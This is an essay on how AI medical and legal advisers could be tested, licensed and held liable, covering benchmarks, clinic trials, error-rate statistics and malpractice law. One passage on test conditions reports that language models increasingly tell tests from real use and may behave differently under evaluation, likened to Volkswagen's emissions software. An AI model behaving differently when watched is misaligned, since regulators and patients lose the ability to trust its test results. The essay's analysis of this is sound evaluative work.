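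The bill's defenders have a reasonable case on other points. Without a deadline, a board of incumbents could block an applicant by never answering. The bill also imposes duties that no consumer health chatbot has now. A licensed company must carry insurance, tell patients when AI is treating them and keep advertising out of the consultation. It owes patients a duty of loyalty, and the state may audit its referrals for signs that it steers them toward its own affiliates. The protection against steering is limited, however, because a company that recommends an affiliated pharmacy can satisfy the duty by disclosing the connection.

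The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a shorter pitch under the same title, argues that consumer apps now face "zero oversight" and that the bill would bring AI "inside the regulatory tent", but the bill would leave many of those apps, including the ones most people use, unlicensed. It exempts advice on non-urgent or chronic conditions, even when the advice goes directly to the patient. A chatbot could therefore tell a patient what might be causing her cough, or whether to keep taking lisinopril, without a license.

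A legislature could change most of what makes the bill generous to companies and still keep its main idea. It could require the same number of votes to loosen a rule as to tighten it. It could also keep the 90-day deadline but treat a missed deadline as a refusal that the company could challenge in court. A slow agency would still have to explain its delay, and patients would not encounter a system before the agency had finished examining it.

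## What evidence would show that an AI is fit to practice?

A licensing exam tests only a little of what a doctor needs to know, but the board can assume a lot about anyone who does well on it. Someone who can explain why a high potassium level is dangerous has almost certainly spent years in classrooms and on hospital wards, where she also learned to take a history, notice that a patient looks ill and ask for help. People who have one of these abilities tend to have the others, and the supervised year exposes many of those who don't.

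A language model can answer the same questions without the rest. It learned from text that may have included the questions or close copies of them, so a high score is weak evidence of skills that the examination doesn't test. The question writer has also already picked out the relevant facts. An examination question about the woman on lisinopril would give her blood pressure and a potassium of 5.9 and ask what to do next. In the clinic, the hard part is discovering that nobody has measured her potassium since last year.

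That missing step matters a lot in diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letters and took the histories of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis they reached at that point matched the one finally accepted.

### Scores near the ceiling

In August 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for clinicians, announced that its AI had scored 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97% (Discoveries in Health Policy, *OpenEvidence (AI for Docs) Gets 100% on US Medical Licensing Exam*, 2025). People need roughly 60% to pass. In September 2026 OpenEvidence's Darwin model got the first perfect score on MedQA, a standard set of questions in the style of that examination (Bruce, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*,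 2026). The examination can no longer distinguish the leading systems from one another, much less show which of them are safe.

An AI's percentile on the bar exam depends on who it is compared with. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth of test-takers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that the comparison group included unusually many people who had failed before. He estimated that, among those who passed, GPT-4 ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, the part closest to a lawyer's work.

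Developers and researchers have since built benchmarks from professional tasks. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes two of them. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations in which a clinician asks for help, and physicians wrote the marking scheme for each. PhysicianBench gives an AI agent 100 cases in an electronic health record, across 21 specialties, and checks 670 points along the way, partly by inspecting what the agent changed in the record.

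Scores on this kind of test are rising quickly too. On MedAgentBench, which also sets tasks in a medical record system, the best model scored about 70% when researchers published the test in 2025. By August 2026 xAI's Grok 4.6 had reached 95.9%, according to the Russian news report *Grok 4.6 Илона Маска обошел GPT-5.6 Sol и всех остальных конкурентов* (Jin, 2026), though it still failed about one task in 25. These benchmarks are much closer to the job than an examination is, but the agent works only from a record, so they don't test how it would handle a patient who leaves something out.

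### What happened when the public used the chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested that missing part directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024 and assigned them at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

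Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the story. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words, but one chatbot reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended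 lying down in a dark room.

Neither examination questions nor simulated patients, the usual shortcuts, predicted how well real people did with the models. Bean and colleagues matched examination questions to each scenario. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to which scenarios the real people found hard.

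That second finding affects how much weight to give newer results. In June 2026 Nature published an evaluation of MIRA, an AI system that interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and plans treatment. On more than 500 real emergency cases, it reached 87.8% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 78.1% for six physicians, according to Nature Asia. This is a strong result for reasoning about a patient whose answers match the medical notes, but real patients forget, misunderstand and play things down.

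The Oxford study is limited because its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024. Current models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues were unsure whether gains on benchmarks would help users. They want developers to routinely test with real users before release. A regulator could reasonably require this, because the quality of an AI's medical advice depends partly on what people tell it.

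### The Nairobi clinics

Better evidence on clinicians comes from Penda Health, the chain of Kenyan clinics whose staff often disregarded good advice from their AI. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the notes as a clinical officer types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave an AI decision support tool to about half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group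 said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI paid for the study and helped to run it. A bigger worry is that the physicians judged written notes, and the tool prompts people to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When language models did the rating instead, their ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' had, with 22% fewer treatment errors. This is a reason to be cautious about every benchmark in which one model grades another.

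In the randomized trial that followed, from April to July 2025, the tool did not significantly reduce treatment failures. According to Michigan Public (2026), the model was again GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The expert panel judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

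A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool had caught a child's illness that she would have missed. Stories like hers are probably true, but the average effect could still be small, since most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician writes down. A licensing body could judge the tool by the quality of notes, which reviewers can measure in a few thousand visits, but notes are a poor stand-in for health. Deaths and hospital admissions are the outcomes that matter, but there were only 33 in the whole trial. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

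Evaluators can narrow the gap by examining the patient instead of relying on the notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic treated the same patients and rated both plans without knowing which was which, and the researchers ran laboratory tests for common conditions. Because the physicians saw the patients themselves, they could notice what the notes left out.

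### AI that deals with patients directly

Trials of AI that talks to real patients are still few, and most measure something other than whether patients got better.

The largest of these trials tested PreA, a purpose-built chatbot that takes a history, suggests a diagnosis and writes a referral report before the patient sees a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, published in January 2026, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go without. Specialists spent 3.14 minutes with patients who had used it alone and 4.41 minutes with those who had not used it. They also rated the coordination of care much higher. Patients did as well without staff help as with it, which the researchers take as proof that the chatbot can operate autonomously. It can conduct the interview autonomously, but a specialist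 saw every patient afterward, and the main outcomes were time, coordination and ease of communication. A shorter consultation could mean that the chatbot had done the groundwork or that the specialist asked fewer questions.

Google's AMIE, a conversational system built on Gemini models, was tested in a smaller and more closely watched study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, 100 patients in Boston chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it for safety reasons, but none did. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Blinded reviewers rated its management plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the clinicians who saw the patients,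 but less practical and less cost-effective.

The safety record needs some qualification. The preprint counted three chats in which the supervising physician commented or corrected something. Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version on October 8, 2026, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) later put the number of such chats at up to six. Six in 100 would fit a true rate of about 2% to 13%.

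The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health. Two conversations had to end because the patient wanted to discuss one of those subjects instead of the complaint on the appointment. The nurse practitioner in the lisinopril example could have carried on when her patient brought up something else.

Results for mental health chatbots, which several states now restrict, are mixed. In a randomized trial published in March 2025, Heinz and colleagues found that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among users of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, than among people on a waiting list (summarized in Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*). Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*,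 reported in November that a chatbot did not help women with anxiety or depression around the time of childbirth. A finding about one chatbot and one group of patients doesn't establish whether other chatbots work or other patients benefit.

### Legal research tools

Law has less evidence of this kind, because nobody routinely tracks how legal advice turns out for clients. In the best-known independent test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put just over 200 research questions to AI tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers, and graded the answers. Some of the publishers had advertised their tools as free of invented citations. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research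 about a third of the time. GPT-4, working without a legal database, did so 43% of the time.

The products have changed since. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT all scored higher than a group of lawyers on American research questions. Both results can be right, but a law firm deciding what to buy in December 2026 can't rely fully on either, because the vendors have probably replaced the versions tested.

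### How many cases are enough?

If reviewers find no errors in a run of cases handled by an AI system, its true error rate is still unlikely to be exactly zero, but the run can be used to estimate how high the rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n.

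| Cases in a row without an error | The true error rate could still be as high as | Errors that rate would cause in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Utah requires 250 prescriptions before it loosens its checks on a group of drugs, which corresponds to the second row. Even 250 prescriptions without an error would show only that errors are rarer than about one in 83. To show that they are rarer than one in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

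The range is even wider when a study finds a few errors. In Doctronic's study, the AI and the clinicians disagreed on treatment in four of the 500 visits, or 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%.

Small samples also make pass marks unreliable. Legion Health's 98% mark allows its software at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests. Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about once in eight tries, and software with a rate of 1% would fail about once in nine.

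These calculations understate how high the AI's error rate could be, because they assume that reviewers notice every error, and clinicians often miss them. If reviewers catch half of the errors, 250 cases with no detected errors are compatible with an error rate of 2.4%.

They also assume that the cases include the dangerous ones. Suppose one in 200 people who ask to renew lisinopril has a dangerously high potassium level. A phase of 250 renewals would include about one such person on average, and would have a better than one-in-four chance of including none. The software could ignore potassium and still finish the phase with a clean record. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of these patients, a regulator would need to see it handle about 300 of them without a miss, which at this rate means watching about 60,000 renewals.

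It is far cheaper to test a system on the most dangerous cases. A regulator could collect the records of 300 past patients whose blood tests came back high, mix them with ordinary ones, and see whether the software stops those patients' prescription renewals. An armed force could test targeting software on a few hundred sites that were once military and are now schools or clinics. Such a test wouldn't give the overall error rate, but it would show whether the system fails in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

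### What examiners of people never face

A doctor's skills change little in the month after she passes her boards, but an AI's underlying model can be replaced partway through a study. In Google's study of its medical AI, AMIE, the system had become slow after 50 conversations, so the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality and may well have been right. But the 100 conversations without a safety stop were split evenly between two systems, and 50 such conversations rule out only safety-stop rates above about 6% for each system, at 95% confidence.

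Penda's tool also lets its operators swap in another model at will. The standing instructions a company gives its model can change how it behaves. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google's health app offered patients three versions of an assistant that differed only in those instructions, and the researchers treated each as a separate arm of the trial. Trials also take time. The randomized results from Penda, for a model that OpenAI released in 2024, appeared in June 2026, about a year after the last patient enrolled.

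Repeating a trial after each update isn't feasible, but a developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have physicians read only the ones where the answers differ. If 10,000 past prescription renewals produce 150 differences, physicians could read them in a few hours. This method would miss any error that both versions share, so it can check updates but can't replace the original trial.

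Software also repeats its mistakes. If two nurse practitioners working separately each miss a particular problem 10% of the time, both will miss it in about 1% of patients, so a second opinion helps a lot. If two clinics run the same software and it misses the problem in a certain kind of patient, the second clinic will usually miss it too. The software may make no more errors than people do, but its errors fall repeatedly on the same patients. This contrast isn't perfect, because the Oxford transcripts show that a model can also give opposite answers to nearly identical questions.

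The third difficulty is that a system may behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Language models can do this without being programmed to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to predict from test results how they will behave in use. People also behave better for examiners, but few could keep that up through a year of hospital training.

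The format of a test can also distort results without the model being aware of it. Early in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In a partial replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), letting the models answer naturally raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and forcing them to choose a letter from A to D caused some of the failures. A second, closer replication did not support the conclusion that natural conversation solves the problem. The headline failure rate was therefore partly a result of the questionnaire, which a licensing body would have to calibrate before using the result for or against a company.

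### Testing where the system will work

Testing on live cases reduces several of these difficulties. In a silent trial, the software processes real patients' cases as they arrive, but nobody sees its answers until afterward. Penda built this into AI Consult as a "shadow mode", which ran in the background for clinicians who did not have access to the tool and recorded the alerts it would have shown. During the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left the problem uncorrected almost as often as clinicians who never saw them, which no benchmark could have shown. Penda therefore began coaching its staff.

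A silent trial can be run without any sign that it is a test, and it poses no risk to patients. But it can't show how people will react to the answers, which is where most of the damage in the Oxford study happened. A sensible order would be a silent trial first, then supervised use.

The main evidence for repeating the test at each new site is the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool that missed about two-thirds of sepsis patients in an outside test. Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the tool against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an accuracy of 0.63. At the alert level they tested, it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.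 Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then. Epic later revised it and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

Local validation is limited by the number of cases a site handles. Michigan could draw on almost 28,000 patients, but a rural clinic that handles ten renewals a day would need 300 working days to collect 3,000 cases, and the vendor would probably have updated the software several times by then. A small site can detect a gross failure like Epic's, but rare errors will only show up if many sites pool their results by software version.

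Continuous monitoring would have to supply the remaining evidence. A physician who rereads the file that the software used will miss whatever the file lacks. It would be better to give a random sample of patients a blood test soon after their prescriptions are renewed, or to match renewals with later hospital admissions. Before they see any data, the regulator and the developer should also agree on what result would suspend the software, because otherwise they could explain away a bad month.

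### Compared with whom?

An AI's error rate is hard to interpret without a benchmark. Proposals for an AI license mostly compare the AI with a typical practitioner, such as the median test-taker or a reasonably prudent provider, which matches the standard of care in negligence law. But an AI can outperform the average doctor overall and still be far worse for a minority of patients, and the same software may serve all of them.

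A stricter rule would compare the AI with the best clinicians. One argument for this is that a developer can spread an improvement to every clinic at once, which no medical school can do. But the rule would keep out software that provides better care than most people receive.

For someone who can't get an appointment, the alternative is no care, and Therabot's trial made roughly that comparison by testing the chatbot against a waiting list. Beating a waiting list justifies offering the chatbot to people who would otherwise wait, but not replacing therapists with it. The danger is that a health system could use this comparison permanently for poor or remote places and stop trying to recruit staff. But rejecting it would leave people there with nothing while regulators wait for software that matches a specialist.

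The fairest comparison for an AI is usually the care the patient would otherwise have had, so that care has to be measured too. Utah defends its pilot by noting that clinicians often approve refills with little review, but the error rate of those approvals is mostly unknown. Measuring it would take the same seeded cases and follow-up blood tests needed to test the software.

To show that AI is no worse than clinicians, researchers must also fix in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will often miss a real one. If treatment normally fails in 2% of patients and the tolerance is half a percentage point, a trial designed by the usual conventions needs about 12,000 patients in each group. The Penda trial had fewer than 5,000 in each and set no tolerance in advance, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading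 it as proof of equal safety.

Even the lowest comparator can be hard to beat. People with no doctor still have search engines, relatives and their own judgment. The Oxford study's control group used these resources and did better than people with chatbots at working out what was wrong.

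## Who pays when AI advice harms someone?

An AI system that passes every test will still give some bad advice, and some of that advice will injure people. In the United States, the injured person usually has to sue, prove that somebody was at fault and collect the money. Courts developed these rules for decisions made by people, and when AI is involved, each possible defendant has someone else to blame.

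### What a malpractice claim has to prove

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the clinician took on a duty of care by treating her and breached it by falling below the standard of care. She must also show that the breach injured her and that she suffered harm a court can compensate with money, so a doctor whose careless mistake does no damage owes nothing.

Clients who sue their lawyers also struggle to prove causation, because they generally have to show that competent work would have won a better result in the original case. A client whose lawyer cited invented decisions in a hopeless appeal probably has no loss that a court would compensate.

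In most negligence cases, a jury may decide that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. Medicine was long an exception, because courts judged doctors by what doctors customarily did, which expert witnesses described to the jury. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer noted in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that some states had already moved toward asking what a reasonable physician would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed this shift in its restatement of malpractice law. Courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law. The restatement asks what similar providers would regard as competent care in the circumstances. Custom remains important evidence, but a jury may find a common practice incompetent. The restatement isn't binding in a state until that state adopts it.

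The difference between the tests matters for AI because doctors' habits are changing quickly. In an AMA survey, 81% of physicians said they use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). Under the older test, a patient could hardly complain that her doctor had not run an AI check until most doctors ran one, while the newer test would let her complain as soon as good evidence showed that competent doctors should. The survey doesn't show that any particular use is customary, though, because it counts every professional use and the average physician reported only 2.3.

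### Four cases

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the standard analysis of when a doctor is liable. Liability depends on whether the doctor followed the AI's advice, whether the advice was right, and whether it was standard care.

| What the doctor does | If the AI advised standard care | If the AI advised something else |
|---|---|---|
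| Follows advice that is right | No injury | No injury |
| Rejects advice that is wrong | No injury | No injury |
| Follows advice that is wrong | Injury, no liability | Injury, doctor liable |
| Rejects advice that is right | Injury, doctor liable | Injury, no liability |

The doctor is liable only if she departs from standard care and the patient is injured, whatever the AI advised. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues therefore thought that the safest way to use medical AI was to confirm what the doctor had already decided. That would waste the AI's most valuable advice, which is advice that improves on standard care.

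They expected the law to change in stages. Doctors would be able to cite the AI to defend a departure from standard care well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting its advice, HealthExec reported. Eventually, AI might become part of the standard of care. By June 2026, *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* described an emerging argument that a physician could be negligent for not using an accurate tool that would have prevented an error. Most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible when AI only assists.

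### What mock jurors think

Tobia and colleagues tested the analysis on people who could serve on a jury. In March 2020 they gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. In each version, an AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

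| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects, gives standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects, gives nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, of the two doctors who gave the standard dose, the one who agreed with the AI scored 1.22 points higher than the one who overrode it. The gap was the same between the two who gave the nonstandard dose. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised a doctor's score by the same amount whichever dose she gave, which Price and colleagues' analysis would not predict.

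By 2023 the advantage had shrunk to 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had expected it to grow as AI became more common. The two studies recruited people through different companies, and the second excluded nearly half of its American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, so differences in sampling may explain part of the drop. The second study also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The physicians also thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it.

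In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University, published in NEJM AI, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. When participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, fewer sided with the patient, which gives hospitals a reason to record and disclose a tool's error rates.

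None of these participants heard expert witnesses argue or had to agree with other jurors, and most real claims settle out of court. Still, the experiments all point to a worrying incentive. A doctor who rejects bad advice gets no credit, because no injury follows and nobody sues. If she rejects good advice, the log will contain the AI's warning. Doctors already accept too much bad AI advice in studies, and fear of a lawsuit would push them to accept more.

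### One injury and three defendants

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril gets her care at a clinic owned by a hospital. A heart specialist elsewhere has added spironolactone. Doctors often combine the two drugs, but both raise potassium, so the patient needs regular blood tests. The specialist's letter, scanned into her record, uses the brand name Aldactone. The hospital's AI system reads the record, leaves spironolactone off her medication list and recommends renewing the lisinopril. Her doctor approves the renewal in under a minute. Three weeks later her potassium is so high that her heart stops, and she survives with brain damage.

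In a claim against the doctor, duty and harm are easy to prove. On breach, the patient's expert will testify that a competent doctor reads a specialist's letter or asks what else the patient takes. The defense expert will reply that nobody rereads scanned letters for a routine renewal, and that the hospital bought the system to read them. If the doctor's colleagues work the same way, this defense is good under the custom test and weaker under the American Law Institute's test. The patient must also show that a blood test would probably have caught the problem in time, which is hard if she had a stomach illness that week and her kidneys failed suddenly.

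Many claims end before any of this comes up because the likely payout doesn't justify the expense. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings and pay for the experts in advance, and doctors win most of the cases that juries decide. If the woman had recovered after two nights in the hospital, she probably would not have found a lawyer.

The patient can sue the hospital for the doctor's mistake, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. That claim fails if the doctor wasn't negligent, and it may fail if he is an independent contractor, as many hospital doctors are. She can also sue the hospital over its choice of AI system. Validation, training and auditing all fall within a hospital's duties, according to Medical Economics (2025). But she would have to show that a careful hospital would have tested the system on brand names, and few hospitals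 test that thoroughly.

The best evidence against a hospital may be in its own incident reports, but state laws often keep these from plaintiffs so that staff will report errors honestly. A good safety program would plant known errors among the cases the hospital's reviewers check and count how many they miss, but this also creates a record of what the hospital knew. Unless the law protects such tests or gives hospitals credit for them, some hospital lawyers will advise against running them.

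**The developer.** Product liability requires a defect but, in principle, not proof that the maker was careless. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product at all. Where it is, many states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. This error helps her case because a simple table matching brand names to ingredients would have caught it. If a language model had instead dropped one medicine from one list in a thousand, she could not point to a missing component.

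The developer will add that its manual told clinicians to check the list. In most states, the maker of a drug or device meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the software developer escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The case reached the state's supreme court in 2023. Patients don't sign such agreements and rarely know of them.

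Each defendant can argue that another should have caught the error. The doctor relied on the hospital's system, the hospital on the developer's testing, and the developer on the doctor. They may also have agreed on who pays through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover another's legal costs.

FDA authorization can block the third claim. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal law bars most state-law claims over the design and labeling of devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route, such as UpDoc's insulin software, have much less protection. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether a third route, the FDA's De Novo process for new kinds of lower-risk device, also blocks such claims. The case didn't involve AI, but Medical Economics notes that many AI devices take the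 same route. One perverse result is that a patient may find it easier to sue over software that no regulator examined than over software the FDA examined most closely.

### Suits against chatbot companies

If the woman had asked a chatbot whether to keep taking lisinopril, there would be no doctor to blame. The leading American cases against chatbot companies, except Nippon's suit against OpenAI, concern suicide rather than medical or legal advice. Courts will probably apply the reasoning in the suicide cases more widely.

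Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In the May 2025 ruling, the Florida judge declined to treat chatbot output as speech and let her product liability claims go ahead. The judge accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

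The line between design and ideas is hard to draw for advice. A missing age check or a failure to stop a conversation about suicide is plainly a matter of design. It is much less clear how a court would classify a sentence telling a patient that two drugs are safe together.

Companies that deploy a chatbot have weaker grounds for denying liability. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

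Martin Hilbert, a University of California, Davis professor who studies algorithms in society, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Alabama case shows that this isn't yet a reliable rule when a doctor makes the final decision.

Victims of military mistakes have almost no way to get compensation. US law bars most claims against the government over combat or injuries abroad, and the courts have extended some of that protection to government contractors. A commander can be punished under the doctrine of command responsibility, but this does not compensate the victims. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military made condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed, without accepting legal liability.

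### The reasonable computer and strict liability

In "The Reasonable Computer" (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that courts should judge an autonomous system's mistakes by the negligence test that applies to people, provided the company can show that the system is safer than a reasonable person doing the same job. The court would compare what the computer did with what a competent person would have done, without needing to look inside the software. Once computers were clearly better than people, courts would hold people to the computers' standard too.

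He was criticizing strict liability, under which the maker pays for injuries its product causes even if nobody was careless. Suppose clinicians who renew a million prescriptions injure 200 patients and are negligent in half of those cases. An AI that does the same work injures 100. If every patient with a valid claim sues, the clinicians pay for 100 injuries. Under strict liability the developer also pays for 100, although its system hurt half as many people. A clinic choosing on cost would have no reason to prefer the safer option.

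The case for strict liability is that the developer knows most about the system, can fix it everywhere at once and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. Patients usually can't find out why the software failed, and under strict liability they don't have to. Strict product liability usually still requires a defect, so it is milder than the version in the example. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court.

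Abbott's test works well for the woman on lisinopril, since a competent clinician knows that Aldactone is spironolactone, but less well for mistakes that competent people also make. If a careful doctor might have overlooked the missing blood test too, the patient gets nothing, even though the developer could have prevented the same injury in thousands of clinics with one change. Under his test, the court must also decide how safe the system is overall before it knows which rule applies, and this requires trial evidence that rarely exists.

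### The AMA's rule

The AMA's brief of October 29, 2026 takes a middle position. Under its test of authority, information and ability to prevent harm, developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can "meaningfully exercise", as Nonalgorithmic summarizes it. The AMA also wants to limit indemnification clauses that vendors use to shift risk to others (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

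Under this rule, the developer would bear most of the blame for the missed interaction, because it could have matched the drug names. The hospital would bear some if it knew that outside letters arrived as scans. The doctor's share would depend on whether the letter was one click away or buried in 400 pages. This seems fair, but a jury would have to work out the shares from evidence that the developer and the hospital hold.

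In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI they used as intended injures patients. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and it would hold hospitals and insurers responsible for errors by tools they make doctors use. That last point is sound, because choosing a tool is part of what makes a doctor responsible for it.

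The shield is more doubtful because the developer decides what "as intended" means. If the manual tells doctors to verify every medicine, the doctor who approved the renewal in under a minute wasn't using the system as intended, and the shield wouldn't protect him. If the manual is vague, he is protected and the patient can't recover damages from him. In a state that let the developer rely on its licensing agreement, as Alabama did, she might then have only the hospital left to sue. A legislature could avoid this by protecting the doctor only when the patient can recover from someone else.

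### Insurance and caps

The Cicero Institute's model bill would license companies to treat patients through AI. Under the bill, a licensed company owes a provider's duty of care to any patient who reasonably relies on its AI service, and it can be liable in the ordinary way. It must carry malpractice insurance comparable to that of human specialists. The bill suggests coverage of $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. If the company closes, its coverage must continue for as long as patients can sue, plus one year.

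Those sums suit a person better than software. A surgeon can injure only so many patients in a year, but if one flaw in an AI service injures 40, a $3 million policy leaves $75,000 for each. However, the bill requires regulators to consider the number of patients, so a state could require much more coverage.

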